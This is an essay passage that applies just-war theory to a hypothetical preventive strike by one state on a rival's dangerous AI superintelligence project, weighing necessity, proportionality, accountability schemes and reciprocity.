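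Another of McMahan's cases is closer to that of a dangerous laboratory with well-meaning developers. A five-year-old has a rare combination of genes and, even with the best treatment, a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan allows that it might be permissible to lock the child up to protect others. This would still be an injustice, because the child has committed no crime, and society would owe the child compensation and as normal a life as possible. By analogy, Arden might be permitted to stop a Borian project whose developers meant no harm, but it would have to use the gentlest effective method and pay for the damage. But no one has evidence this strong about an AI project.

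McMahan's cases also suggest a moral reason for having a treaty. McMahan imagines that Iraq had possessed forbidden weapons in 2003, in violation of the 1991 ceasefire. The violation might not have justified war by itself, but it could have done so together with the danger the weapons posed. Similarly, if Boria broke an AI treaty with a secret training run, it would wrong the other members as well as endanger them. They would then have a stronger moral case against Boria than against a country that had never joined.

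Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a weaker example of a justified attack than McMahan suggests. Eleven people died, though he writes that there were no casualties, and the raid appears to have led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme.

### When the danger is uncertain and the victims aren't

Suppose Arden has good evidence, but not proof, that one hall of the Borian complex contains a dangerous project. The other halls run services for hospitals and banks. An attack is necessary only if less harmful measures, such as an inspection, a ban on selling Boria replacement chips or cutting one cable, would not work. It can be a last resort even if Arden hasn't tried options that would plainly take too long. If the training run ends next week, six months of talks are no alternative. But if Arden has spent the past year refusing to talk, it is partly responsible for the shortage of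 time.

An attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm it prevents must be large enough to justify the harm it causes. Bellaby explains that this comparison includes all of an attack's harms, but only the benefits connected with its just cause. Arden must therefore count the patients who would die when the hospitals lost their records and the people who couldn't get their wages, but it can't count the lead its own AI companies would gain while Boria rebuilt.

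Proportionality protects people much less when leaders believe that extinction is at stake. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people, the project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the strike has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The strike then has a 2% chance overall of preventing a catastrophe, so counting lives alone, it breaks even if the catastrophe would kill 5,000 people. If killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, the break-even point rises to 50,000. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, the strike would save about 160 million lives in expectation, and no plausible number of deaths inside the complex could outweigh that. Only the risk of starting a wider war, or of making Boria's next project more dangerous, is large enough to affect the result.

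The researchers raise a similar difficulty. McMahan thinks people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they are soldiers. That could include a civilian who knowingly designs a system for conquest, but not someone who thinks the system will cure diseases, and Arden is unlikely to know what each engineer believes. Killing an engineer might not even stop the work, since other people could probably continue it. Arden should aim at the equipment, when the fewest people are in the building.

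### Acting on behalf of everyone

The possibility of human extinction strengthens the case for acting. Nobody could repair the harm or compensate the victims, and every country has a reason to prevent extinction, including those with no dispute with Boria.

A danger to all of humanity also weakens some of the limits on force. Luban's rule that only the likely victim may strike excludes most countries in an ordinary dispute, but not when everyone is a potential victim. Arden's leaders could present an attack on a commercial competitor as a rescue of humanity, and they might sincerely believe it. If no catastrophe followed, they could say that the attack had prevented one. Luban points out that after a preventive war has begun, nobody can ever know whether the original fear was correct.

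Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose a way to check a government's claims when it wants to use force preventively. The government makes a contract with a diverse group of states, presents its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards. If that body finds that the government made inaccurate claims or used disproportionate force, the government faces sanctions. States that opposed the action can also face sanctions if the evaluation goes against them. If the Council blocks the proposal, the government can take it to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own checks before and after the action.

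The attacker could also deposit money beforehand to pay compensation if the reviewers ruled against it, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. To stop an attacker from vetoing an unwelcome report, the Security Council could decide in advance that votes on the review were procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to those.

Suppose Arden deposited $11 billion, roughly the cost of the Borian complex, and thought it had a 30% chance of losing the money. The expected loss of $3.3 billion might discourage a strike intended mainly to help Arden's companies. It wouldn't deter leaders who feared extinction, but Boria's victims could still collect the money if those leaders were wrong.

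The scheme has serious weaknesses when applied to AI. A public hearing would give Boria time to copy the model's weights and look for the informer. A closed hearing might avoid this, but China sits on the Security Council, and Beijing would have little trust in a coalition of democracies. If Boria admitted reviewers, they could find out what was in the building, but not whether the project would have caused a disaster. Sanctions against states that wrongly opposed action would be useless if the disaster killed everyone.

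Even so, Arden could adopt part of the proposal unilaterally. It could record its evidence before acting, deposit the compensation money and name the outsiders who would later judge its decision. If its leaders refused even these steps, their own officials would have a reason to doubt the case for attacking.

### If Arden is building the same technology

Arden may be running its own superintelligence project. In a review for the CIA's journal, Gartin (2023) quotes Fabre's principle that "We cannot claim a fundamental right that we deny to others."

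McMahan applies a similar test to the American case for invading Iraq. The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, recent wars and hostile language. Critics replied that the United States also had such weapons, had recently fought aggressive wars and was making threats. No American official would have agreed that this justified an Iraqi attack on the United States. Arden can test its own case by listing its objections to the Borian complex, such as secrecy, size and weak safeguards, and checking how many apply to its own laboratory. It can't set itself apart by claiming good intentions, because most countries believe they have them.

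Arden can be a hypocrite and still be right about the danger. If Boria's project might kill everyone, people in Arden have a reason to want it stopped. But Arden's own project affects whether an attack is necessary. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one doing so is 19%. Stopping Boria's project would reduce this to 10%, but Arden could achieve the same reduction by stopping its own project, without any risk of war.

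Arden may fairly reply that stopping alone would let Boria win. But that is a reason to offer, before making any threats, to stop if Boria does too. The offer would also have to be sincere, because if Boria accepted and Arden carried on, Arden could no longer claim to be protecting humanity from the technology.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does better on the test of reciprocity than its critics sometimes suggest, because it would leave each side's projects exposed to the other. But a government that fortifies its own project while demanding access to its rival's is claiming a right that it denies its rival.

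Arden therefore owes Boria the same inspections and red line that it demands for itself, and any safety methods that could help prevent a Borian accident. It also owes something to countries with no frontier AI projects, which bear the risk of both projects without a say in either. Arden could let their experts examine its safeguards and promise them a share of the benefits if its project succeeds.
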